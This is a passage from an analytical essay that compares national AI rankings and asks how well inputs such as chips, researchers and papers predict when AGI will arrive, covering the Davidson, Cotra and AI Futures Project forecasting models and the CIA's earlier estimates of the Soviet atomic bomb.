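Compilers also change their own methods. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and streamlined the set of indicators. According to AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, a summary for exam candidates, the number of indicators used for ranking fell from 42 to 23 and the number of pillars from eight to seven. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reported that India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024. The earlier edition had ranked India fourth for 2023, so India rose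 only one place from the rank Stanford first published. The United Kingdom's rank for 2023 also changed, from third in the earlier edition to sixth in the next.

Outside the top three, small differences in score are enough to cause such moves. In the 2025 edition, South Korea in fourth place and Canada in tenth were 1.7 points apart. Fattorini and colleagues advise readers to treat the lower ranks more flexibly.

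### What the indices claim to measure

The rankings disagree partly because their compilers state different aims. The table combines a 2024 comparison by Fattorini and colleagues with WITSA's (2026) description of its own new index. WITSA is an international alliance of technology industry associations.

| Index | What it is meant to measure | Indicators | Countries or economies |
|---|---|---|---|
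| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford HAI) | AI activity, development and impact | 42 | 36 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services | 39 | 193 |
| AI Preparedness Index (International Monetary Fund) | Readiness to adopt AI | 29 | 174 |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | AI implementation, innovation and investment | 122 | 83 |
| Global AI Index (WITSA) | AI capability of economies | 83 | 105 |

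None of these five aims mentions AGI. Two concern the use of AI, and a country could rank first on either without training a model. WITSA uses "capability" to mean what an economy can do, such as forming AI companies, rather than what an AI system can do.

Stanford HAI's paper defines vibrancy as activity, development and impact, but the institute announced the results under the title *Global AI Power Rankings*. A reader who sees only that title could easily mistake the ranking for a forecast of who will win.

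The choice between totals and rates matters as much as the label. The Vibrancy Tool's per-capita scores for 2023 put Luxembourg first, well ahead of the United States. Even without the population adjustment, Luxembourg came within a point of China on economic competitiveness, because several indicators in that category are rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills. A small country can score highly on rates but have too few researchers and chips to train a leading model.

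Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) address AGI directly in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, defining it as AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They estimate when AGI might arrive from forecasts, trends in what AI systems can do, and possible shortages of computing power, data and better algorithms. They then assess Europe's position, including its chips, funding and staff, but do not produce a ranking. They use national figures to assess how well Europe would cope with AGI or compete over it, and their estimate of when AGI might arrive does not depend on a country score.

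### Governments that chase the score

A government can raise its place in a ranking by improving its AI industry or by improving only what the ranking counts. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

One of the Vibrancy Tool's indicators gives a country 100 if it has a national AI strategy and 0 if it doesn't. Under the 2024 weights, publishing a first strategy would add 4.4 points to a country's overall score, enough to have lifted a country from tenth place in 2023 to about level with France in sixth. The quality of the strategy doesn't affect the score. Most leading countries already have a strategy, so they can no longer gain points this way, but they can still raise their scores by passing more laws that mention AI.

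Other indicators are harder to raise without doing something useful. A country cannot cheaply fake a large supercomputer, for example. But a government might build one for its universities because it will appear on a public list, even though local AI companies needed cheaper electricity instead.

Campello and colleagues write that global rankings influence national AI strategies. Stanford HAI says its tool identifies indicators "to guide policy decisions". AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* presented India's jump as proof that coordinated policy brings rapid advancement, without noting that the new method had lowered India's starting rank. None of this shows that a government has changed a policy to raise its rank, so the concern rests on the incentive to do so rather than on a documented case. If governments did respond to that incentive, the scores would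 become less reliable each year, and readers could not easily tell.

### One large laboratory or ten small ones

National totals of a single input, such as computing power, avoid the problem of weights, but a laboratory can train a model only with the chips it controls.

A country with 100 units of computing power spread equally over ten laboratories has 2.5 times as much in total as a rival with 40 units in a single laboratory. But each of the first country's laboratories has only 10 units, so if all laboratories devote the same share of their chips to their largest training run, the rival's run is four times as large. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, the rival can train a model with twice as many parameters on twice as much text. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in an earlier example, the country with more chips would be about six months behind.

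In general,

largest training run = national total × leading laboratory's share × share of its chips used for that run

The country with 100 units would overtake its rival only if one of its laboratories controlled more than 40% of the total. A new company with 10 units would raise the national total by 10%, but the largest training run would not grow.

In practice, the ratio between the countries' totals differs from the ratio between their leading laboratories. The estimates in the previous section gave the United States five to seven times as much computing power as China, but the Institute for Progress put the gap between the two countries' top laboratories at 16-fold. If these estimates are comparable, the leading American laboratories control two to three times as large a share of their country's supply as the leading Chinese ones do. The estimates come from different methods and dates,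 so the exact figure is unreliable.

Model development is highly concentrated. In 2025 Alibaba released 11 of China's 30 notable models, and LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five. Britain, France and Canada had one each, so a single organisation accounted for each country's total. These figures may overstate the dominance of companies that release many similar models and understate that of laboratories such as DeepSeek, which became a serious competitor with very few models.

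Investment is concentrated too. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than twice the combined private AI investment in Britain, France, Canada and South Korea that year. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the idea of a race with China, notes that Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and public share offering. One company's board can therefore make a decision that advances frontier AI more than a whole country's annual investment does.

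Ten small laboratories have an advantage if they try different ideas. Suppose each has a 10% chance of finding a method that makes training four times as efficient. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and that laboratory would match the rival with 40 units. A single large laboratory can also run many small experiments, so the advantage depends on whether ten independent teams would explore more varied ideas than one management would approve.

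If the ten laboratories published their methods or hired one another's staff, all of them would soon benefit from the discovery, and the national total would become a better guide. However, methods that spread easily between companies in one country also tend to spread abroad.

### What crosses borders

Some critics object that a country is the wrong unit, because the people and organisations behind a model rarely belong to one country. Fattorini and colleagues, for example, list Google DeepMind among Britain's strengths and also describe it as a subsidiary of Google, an American company. Its researchers in London work for American owners and may use chips made in Taiwan. An analyst could reasonably credit a model they design to Britain or to the United States. Researchers also change employers and countries, and Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, as earlier sections described.

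Models cross borders most easily of all. The developer of an *open model* publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it, as DeepSeek did with R1. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models trained on R1's answers, some of them built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. The Llama-based models combine American pretraining with Chinese reasoning data, so no rule for assigning them to a single country is obviously right.

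A university in Brazil that downloads an open model such as R1 benefits from DeepSeek's training computation without repeating it, and can use its own chips to adapt the model to new tasks. Brazil's counts of chips and notable models would stay the same. The Vibrancy Tool included an indicator for the proportion of a country's foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) that are openly accessible, but gave it a weight of zero because the data covered only 36% of countries. Even with a positive weight, the indicator would have raised the scores of countries that publish open models, not those that use them.

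Open models help followers more than leaders. A laboratory cannot get ahead of a rival just by downloading the rival's published model, and the rival may have a better one it has not released. The laboratory also needs chips to run the model for many users. Developers that now publish their models' parameters can also stop doing so.

Distillation needs only a stronger model's answers, so it works even when the developer keeps that model's parameters secret. It can save a lot of work, because the weaker model can learn from those answers how to solve problems it would otherwise have to work out by trial and error.

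Distillation can take little computation. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens each (an assumption for illustration), they would total about 302 billion tokens. That is 2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3, so training a model of V3's size on them would take about 2% of V3's training computation. If distillation recovers the six and a half months that the Institute for Progress estimated, a small amount of the right data can help a developer far out of proportion to the computation needed to train on it.

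A distilled model usually learns only what appears in the stronger model's answers, and the stronger model's owner can block suspicious accounts. Like open models, distillation mostly helps followers catch up with the leader. Both therefore weaken the link between a follower's inputs and the quality of its models, but they provide much less evidence that the leader could have built its models with fewer chips.

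### What governments still control

Defenders of national totals can reply that laboratories operate under governments, and that some of the most important constraints stop at the border.

Export controls are the clearest case. US restrictions on chip exports to China apply to every Chinese company, so a laboratory's home country determines which chips it can legally buy. According to Transformer, the Biden administration's policy rested partly on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Smuggling and foreign data centres weaken the controls, but a Chinese laboratory still faces costs and delays that an American one does not.

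Electricity is harder to move than software. A million H100s in Nvidia's standard servers could draw up to 1.3 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, before counting cooling. Generating that power and connecting it to the site usually requires permits and the grid operator's agreement. Negele and colleagues report that electricity costs significantly more in Europe than in the United States and that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Despite high prices, a European company can still train models by renting chips elsewhere, but it then depends on another government's permission.

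Governments can also direct resources. If the country with 100 units in ten laboratories put them all into one national project, that project would have 2.5 times as much computing power as the rival's single laboratory. At 15-fold annual growth, a six-month lag would become a lead of about four months. The national total is best understood as a rough ceiling on what a government could give one project. The project would get less in practice because companies need chips to serve their customers, the chips sit in different buildings, and training one model on a mixture of Huawei and Nvidia hardware would be difficult.

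Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which the article says a serious, large-scale state-led AGI effort would need. It also notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. This does not contradict CSET's earlier conclusion that China genuinely aimed to build AGI, which rested largely on the work of research institutes between 2018 and 2022, because scientists can pursue AGI for years without the government giving them most of the country's chips.

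The chips controlled by the leading laboratories are a better guide to who will reach AGI first than the national total, unless a government begins to pool resources. Evidence of pooling, such as an order to transfer chips from several companies to one project, would justify giving the total more weight. National figures remain useful for judging how far a government could help or obstruct the laboratories on its territory.

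### Inventing AI and spreading it

Another objection to counting papers, patents and notable models is that they measure invention, while a country's strength also depends on how widely its companies and public services use inventions, whoever made them. China's main economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries benefited from electricity when their factories and homes used it, regardless of who held the early patents.

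Suppose country X has a model that makes a typical company 20% more productive, but only a tenth of its companies use it. Country Y's model is weaker, with a gain of 15%, but half of its companies use it. If the companies are of similar size, the average gain is 2% in X and 7.5% in Y. X would rank ahead on counts of notable models, although Y's economy has gained almost four times as much.

Fattorini and colleagues know about this gap. They wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. They say the weight they gave the economy pillar reflects the need for more indicators of adoption.

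This objection bears more on national power than on AGI. AGI will exist once some laboratory has built it, even if no company outside it has used it. A country could put today's AI into every factory and hospital without coming any closer to building AGI. Adoption helps indirectly, because customers' money pays for further training runs. But those customers can live anywhere, and an American laboratory can use revenue from Germany to pay for chips in Texas.

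How much weight a government should give to adoption depends partly on what it expects AGI to do. If the first country to build AGI gained a lasting military and economic advantage, as some Biden officials believed, slower adoption of earlier systems might matter little. In the Trump administration, by contrast, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By Sacks's definition, exports and market share are better measures of success than the distance to AGI.

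According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which can suggest a technology with uses in many industries. Counts of the term in Chinese policy documents may therefore include plans to spread AI through the economy as well as plans to build a system that matches human abilities.

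## Forecasting models that turn inputs into dates for AGI

A country's rank in a composite index does not give a date for AGI. To estimate one, forecasters model how resources turn into better AI systems. In most of these models, inputs such as money, researchers and computing power produce research progress. That progress and larger training runs raise capability, and AGI arrives when capability crosses a threshold, which many forecasters express as an amount of effective compute. National AI metrics mainly measure the inputs, so their value for a forecast depends on how much of its uncertainty comes from those inputs.

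### How researchers turn into progress

Economists describe the link from inputs to progress with a *research production function*. A widely used version, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if better tools make research easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

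Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, unless L rises too. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −1. If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its original value when technology doubles. Technology can keep growing at 2% a year only if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, looked for this pattern. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), it found that research effort rose while research productivity declined across a range of industries, products and firms. An earlier version of their work estimated that the effective number of US researchers grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. At that rate the number doubles about every 16 years, yet technology did not advance faster.

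Because research has diminishing returns, one would expect the number of researchers to rise even during steady progress. A rise suggests acceleration only if it more than offsets those diminishing returns, and a headcount doesn't measure how quickly returns diminish.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same function to AI, where A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so efficiency has doubled with each doubling of effort. That is a good return, but it has depended on very rapid growth in that effort. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and a workforce that tripled every year for a decade would be about 59,000 times as large.

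### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasts AGI without using any measure of AI capability. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson then works out what they should believe about the date of AGI. Someone who thinks only inputs can be measured is in a similar position, so his answer is a good test of how useful this evidence is for forecasting. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply, which is stricter than the definition used here.

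Davidson treats each year as a trial that could have produced AGI with some constant but unknown probability. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance he would have given the very first trial. The number v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and he usually sets it to 1.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace had a rule for such problems that amounts to setting N at 2. With 64 failed years by 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule also implies a 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first year of trying. His central choice for the first trial is 1/300. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is then

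363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The figure of 1/300 comes from comparisons with other kinds of project. One comparison is with 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives probabilities from 1.5% to 8.9%.

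Repeating the calculation for the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, gives 2.6%. The years that brought ChatGPT and its successors thus make AGI by 2036 look less likely, because the formula counts those years only as six more failures and six fewer chances to succeed. Davidson lists the exclusion of evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI as a weakness, and notes that some people consider this evidence the most important.

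He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far, instead of as one year. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the rate for US research as a whole, would get the same forecast under either definition. A faster-growing field gets more trials per year.

This version needs the growth rate of the AI workforce, which none of Davidson's sources reported directly. He instead used the 2019 AI Index's finding that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. His AGI forecast therefore uses a publication count, the kind of metric that compilers split by country. The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on this growth rate and on the first-trial probability, which Davidson stated for a calendar year.

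| First-trial probability | 3% growth | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1/1000 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The forecast rises about 3.4-fold along the middle row and about fourfold up the middle column, so the data and the guess matter about equally here. But the range from 3% to 21% reflects how badly the available sources measured the number of researchers. The newer AI Index totals imply growth of about 8.8% a year between 2013 and 2024, which would put the central forecast near 7%.

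In this version, the chance of AGI by 2036 also can't exceed 20%, the figure that Laplace's rule gives, however fast the workforce grows. Davidson assumes that the field has grown at the same rate since 1956, so faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Because computation was growing quickly, this raises the central estimate to 15%. Davidson then combined the three versions using weights he set by intuition, giving each version 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

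A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, an online explanation of the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson answers that trials are just a convenient way to spread probability over the total amount of effort AGI might require. He argues that other ways of spreading it would give similar results from similar inputs. This answers the objection to trials, but the first-trial probability is still a judgement that can't be derived from counting inputs.

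### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in 2020. She tried to estimate the threshold itself, as an amount of computation. The calculation, often called "Bio Anchors", went roughly as follows:

1. Guess how much computation it would take to train the system, using several comparisons with biology. Some start from the computing capacity of the human brain, and one from all the brains in evolutionary history.
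2. Weight the guesses by plausibility and combine them.
3. Project how fast the largest affordable training run will grow, from trends in spending and in the price of computation.
4. Allow for better algorithms, which reduce the amount needed.
5. Find when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which is defined by its effect on the world, but many readers treated her dates as dates for AGI. Scott Alexander reported her result on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

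In February 2026, Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that Cotra was right about most of the difficult questions, including that progress would come from ever more computation, but that her median now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on John Crox's comparison of the growth rates assumed by Cotra, and by Davidson in a related 2023 model, with Epoch AI's later measurements. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 coming from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms.

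On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the shortfall came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was 200%. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, although they left out the trend toward longer training runs.

A simplified version shows what this does to a date. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. If AGI needed 10³⁵, the gap would be twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. (Cotra averaged over many thresholds, so her own median doesn't match either figure.)

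Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one study, which measured how much computation six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, partly because narrow tasks with clear benchmarks seemed likely to improve faster than general ability. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold depending on how difficult the task is, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

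A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure, rather than an honest mistake about one parameter, had shaped Cotra's conclusion. On this view, if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that only one usable study existed, which left her little freedom. The commenter answered that Cotra changed about five other things when she later shortened her forecast, so the model had room for an earlier date. Neither can prove the point, but a model with several uncertain parameters allows its author to reach a comfortable answer without noticing.

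Other critics objected to the model's structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened yet. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a seemingly complicated model could depend mainly on one or two vague guesses. He was mostly thinking of the falling price of computation and mentioned algorithms only in passing, but his general point was right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for entering important growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

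When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Crox checked the model's growth rates against data, but nobody has checked the threshold. Alexander fairly describes the new date as matching the current mood among forecasters, though that agreement isn't evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030.

The episode gives mixed support for using national metrics. Spending and chip prices, which resemble what governments count, turned out to be important and fairly predictable. But the decisive error was in a quantity that counts of papers, patents or jobs do not measure.

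### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project uses recent evidence about AI systems to set its threshold. It forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its model then simulates how such systems would speed up research until an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the group's version of AGI.

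In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two new ways of estimating how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, so that the model now has three anchors:

- Task length, meaning how long a task an AI system can complete. The group considers this easy to measure but can't say what length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does.
- Coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. This gets the most weight.
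- Revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

A simple version of the uplift method uses three estimates. Kokotajlo's medians are that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone would be reached in May 2028.

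The forecast's weak point is its estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers now, and disagreement over that estimate partly explains why forecasters' dates differ by three years. A study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of four times. If the model starts from 1.04 and the other numbers are unchanged, the milestone moves to spring 2030. If it starts from four and the gain doubles every three and a half months, the milestone comes in mid-2027.

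Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the April update. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, got a 70% chance of the milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the model, but he considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

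The group also compares events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. Progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, without a government or anyone else slowing it down. They are also dates for automated coding, which the group expects to come before AGI.

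Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave almost the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight because the same person chose the parameters for all three, and each anchor feeds into the same model of how effective compute will grow. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but admits that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his own numbers, and that subconscious bias is possible.

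### Which assumptions move the date

Models with a compute threshold use the same formula as the lag between two countries, with the threshold in place of the leader's level:

years to AGI = log(threshold / present effective compute) / log(annual growth)

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows tenfold every 0.85 years (1 / log₁₀(15)). An uncertainty of three powers of ten in the threshold therefore makes the date uncertain by about two and a half years. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra expected, the date would be uncertain by more than five years.

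The table applies the formula to a hypothetical case in which AGI requires a million times today's effective compute. In the base case, each year training computation grows 5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold.

| Change to the base case | Years to AGI | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | – |
| Present computing power is twice what analysts thought | 4.8 | −0.3 |
| Threshold is 1,000 times higher | 7.7 | +2.6 |
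| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 6.9 | +1.8 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 3.5 | −1.6 |
| Training computation grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.9 | +1.8 |

Doubling the count of chips moves the date by about three months. A twofold error would be enormous for a statistical agency, but it changes the date far less than the other errors do. The two rates of algorithmic progress both come from published estimates, and switching from one to the other moves the date by more than three years.

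The last row gives more support to counting inputs. A slowdown in the growth of computing power matters as much as a slowdown in algorithmic progress, so forecasters have good reason to track chip production and laboratory budgets closely. The growth rate of the input used in the largest training runs matters much more than the level of the input in any one year or a country's share of it. In the AI Futures Project's model, growth in both computing power and human labour slows in later years, which spreads out the later dates.

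The formula also takes for granted that some finite amount of effective compute is enough, which better input data can't confirm.

### Where national figures enter

None of these three models converts a country's score, or its share of the world's papers, patents or chips, into a date. Davidson comes closest to using the national statistics described earlier. He measures AI research with a worldwide paper count, and uses the growth of the American research workforce only as a standard for how fast an ordinary field expands. Cotra's calculation concerns the largest training run anyone can afford. The AI Futures Project models the leading company. In its August update, it cites its estimate of China's share of computing power, about 12%, only when grading the AI 2027 scenario. It had too little data to grade the scenario's prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget.

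The number of papers published worldwide grew by about 11% a year in Davidson's data, while staff at the leading laboratories have been growing by 100% to 200%. Using the paper count to represent effort at those laboratories would therefore miss most of the expansion.

Some published work relates national inputs to AI progress but does not give a date for AGI. Douglas and Verstyuk used American investment and staffing to explain the growth of research output and benchmark scores. The Institute for Progress used the ratio of computing power between American and Chinese laboratories to calculate a lag. A forecaster could add such a lag to a date from another model. If the forecast for an American laboratory to reach AGI were mid-2030, a seven-month lag would put the forecast for a Chinese laboratory in early 2031. But if the first date is uncertain by three years either way, that uncertainty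 is much larger than the lag.

Sceptics can fairly say that the forecasters did not build their models on national rankings, even though they had every reason to use informative data. Defenders can answer that all three models depend on inputs, and that Davidson used an AI Index count because he had nothing better. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the defenders' argument supports measuring inputs but does not yet show that they should be measured by country.

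### When AI systems do the research

In the research production function, L stands for human researchers. Economists estimated this relation from human headcounts, so it may stop holding if AI systems take over some of the researchers' work.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in human labour or training computation. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce a better model. Whether each round is larger than the last depends on a product of three numbers:

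return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each number is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and effort both tripled. For the effect of algorithms on capability, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index, on which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. This gives an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

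They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about what 9% growth per point produces over 16 points. At 15% per point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold.

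The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and a speed-up in engineering tasks is larger than the resulting gain in research as a whole. Correcting for both would put the figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the period, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable for the recent past but much less secure as a forecast.

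A shortage of computing power could hold the process back, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. Suitable data may also run short. AI systems may become excellent at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but remain weak at tasks that call for judgement. Progress could then accelerate dramatically within the laboratories without reaching AGI, which has to cover most cognitive tasks.

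Even without self-sustaining acceleration, the number of human researchers becomes a poorer guide. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff, in computing power for experiments and in computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by what a laboratory spends on each. Suppose the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. In one year a laboratory hires nobody, triples its computing power for experiments and runs ten times as much AI labour. Its research effort grows by

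1^0.4 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.1 ≈ 2.2

It has more than doubled its effort, but a hiring count would show no change. A rival that doubled its staff and changed nothing else would look far more active by that count, although its effort would have grown by only 32%.

The relation between hiring and AI progress could even reverse. If companies laid off engineers on reaching the Automated Coder milestone, job adverts for AI engineers might fall just as progress accelerated. A forecaster who treated hiring as a sign of progress would then predict a later date for AGI when the date should be earlier. Companies might also keep their engineers long after AI could replace them, in which case headcount would stay flat despite the progress.

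Counts of computing power should remain more useful, since AI systems that do research run on chips, but national totals don't separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research, and they ask the companies to publish it.

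## Earlier attempts to predict a breakthrough from national effort

Nobody can check a forecasting model's threshold for AGI until AGI arrives, but some similar forecasts about other technologies can now be compared with what happened. American intelligence officers tried to predict the first Soviet atomic bomb partly from uranium supplies. In the 1980s, many people in the West took Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a sign that Japan would overtake them in AI. Political scientists have tried for decades to predict from national statistics which countries will build nuclear weapons.

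### Uranium and the Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The office's nuclear analysts first hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* by the CIA historian Steury (2005). Secrecy soon made that impossible, so they looked at industrial capacity, the resources committed, and the size and location of facilities. The table shows how the forecast changed before the Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

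| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
| December 1947 | 1951 | doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The office repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the bomb had gone off (Burr, 2009).

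The arithmetic behind the June 1947 estimate can be reconstructed. The analysts believed the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The first American test followed 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

The American timeline worked rather well in this calculation, although Steury criticises its use. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946 and the test came 32 months later, so the Soviets moved at almost exactly the American pace. The lower limit was wrong by less than five months, and that error arose because the analysts had the wrong starting point. Their most probable date was wrong by nearly four years, probably because they believed that shortages of uranium and equipment would slow the programme.

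The analysts trusted the uranium figures because they came from prewar geological surveys. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while some Soviet ore contained as little as 1–2%. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

The analysts also had evidence that these figures were too low. A chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was three to five tons a year, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. The Soviets could use it to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would have exhausted the 514 tons in under nine months. The analysts considered this but rejected it,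 reasoning that the estimated reserves could not support such a large project. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

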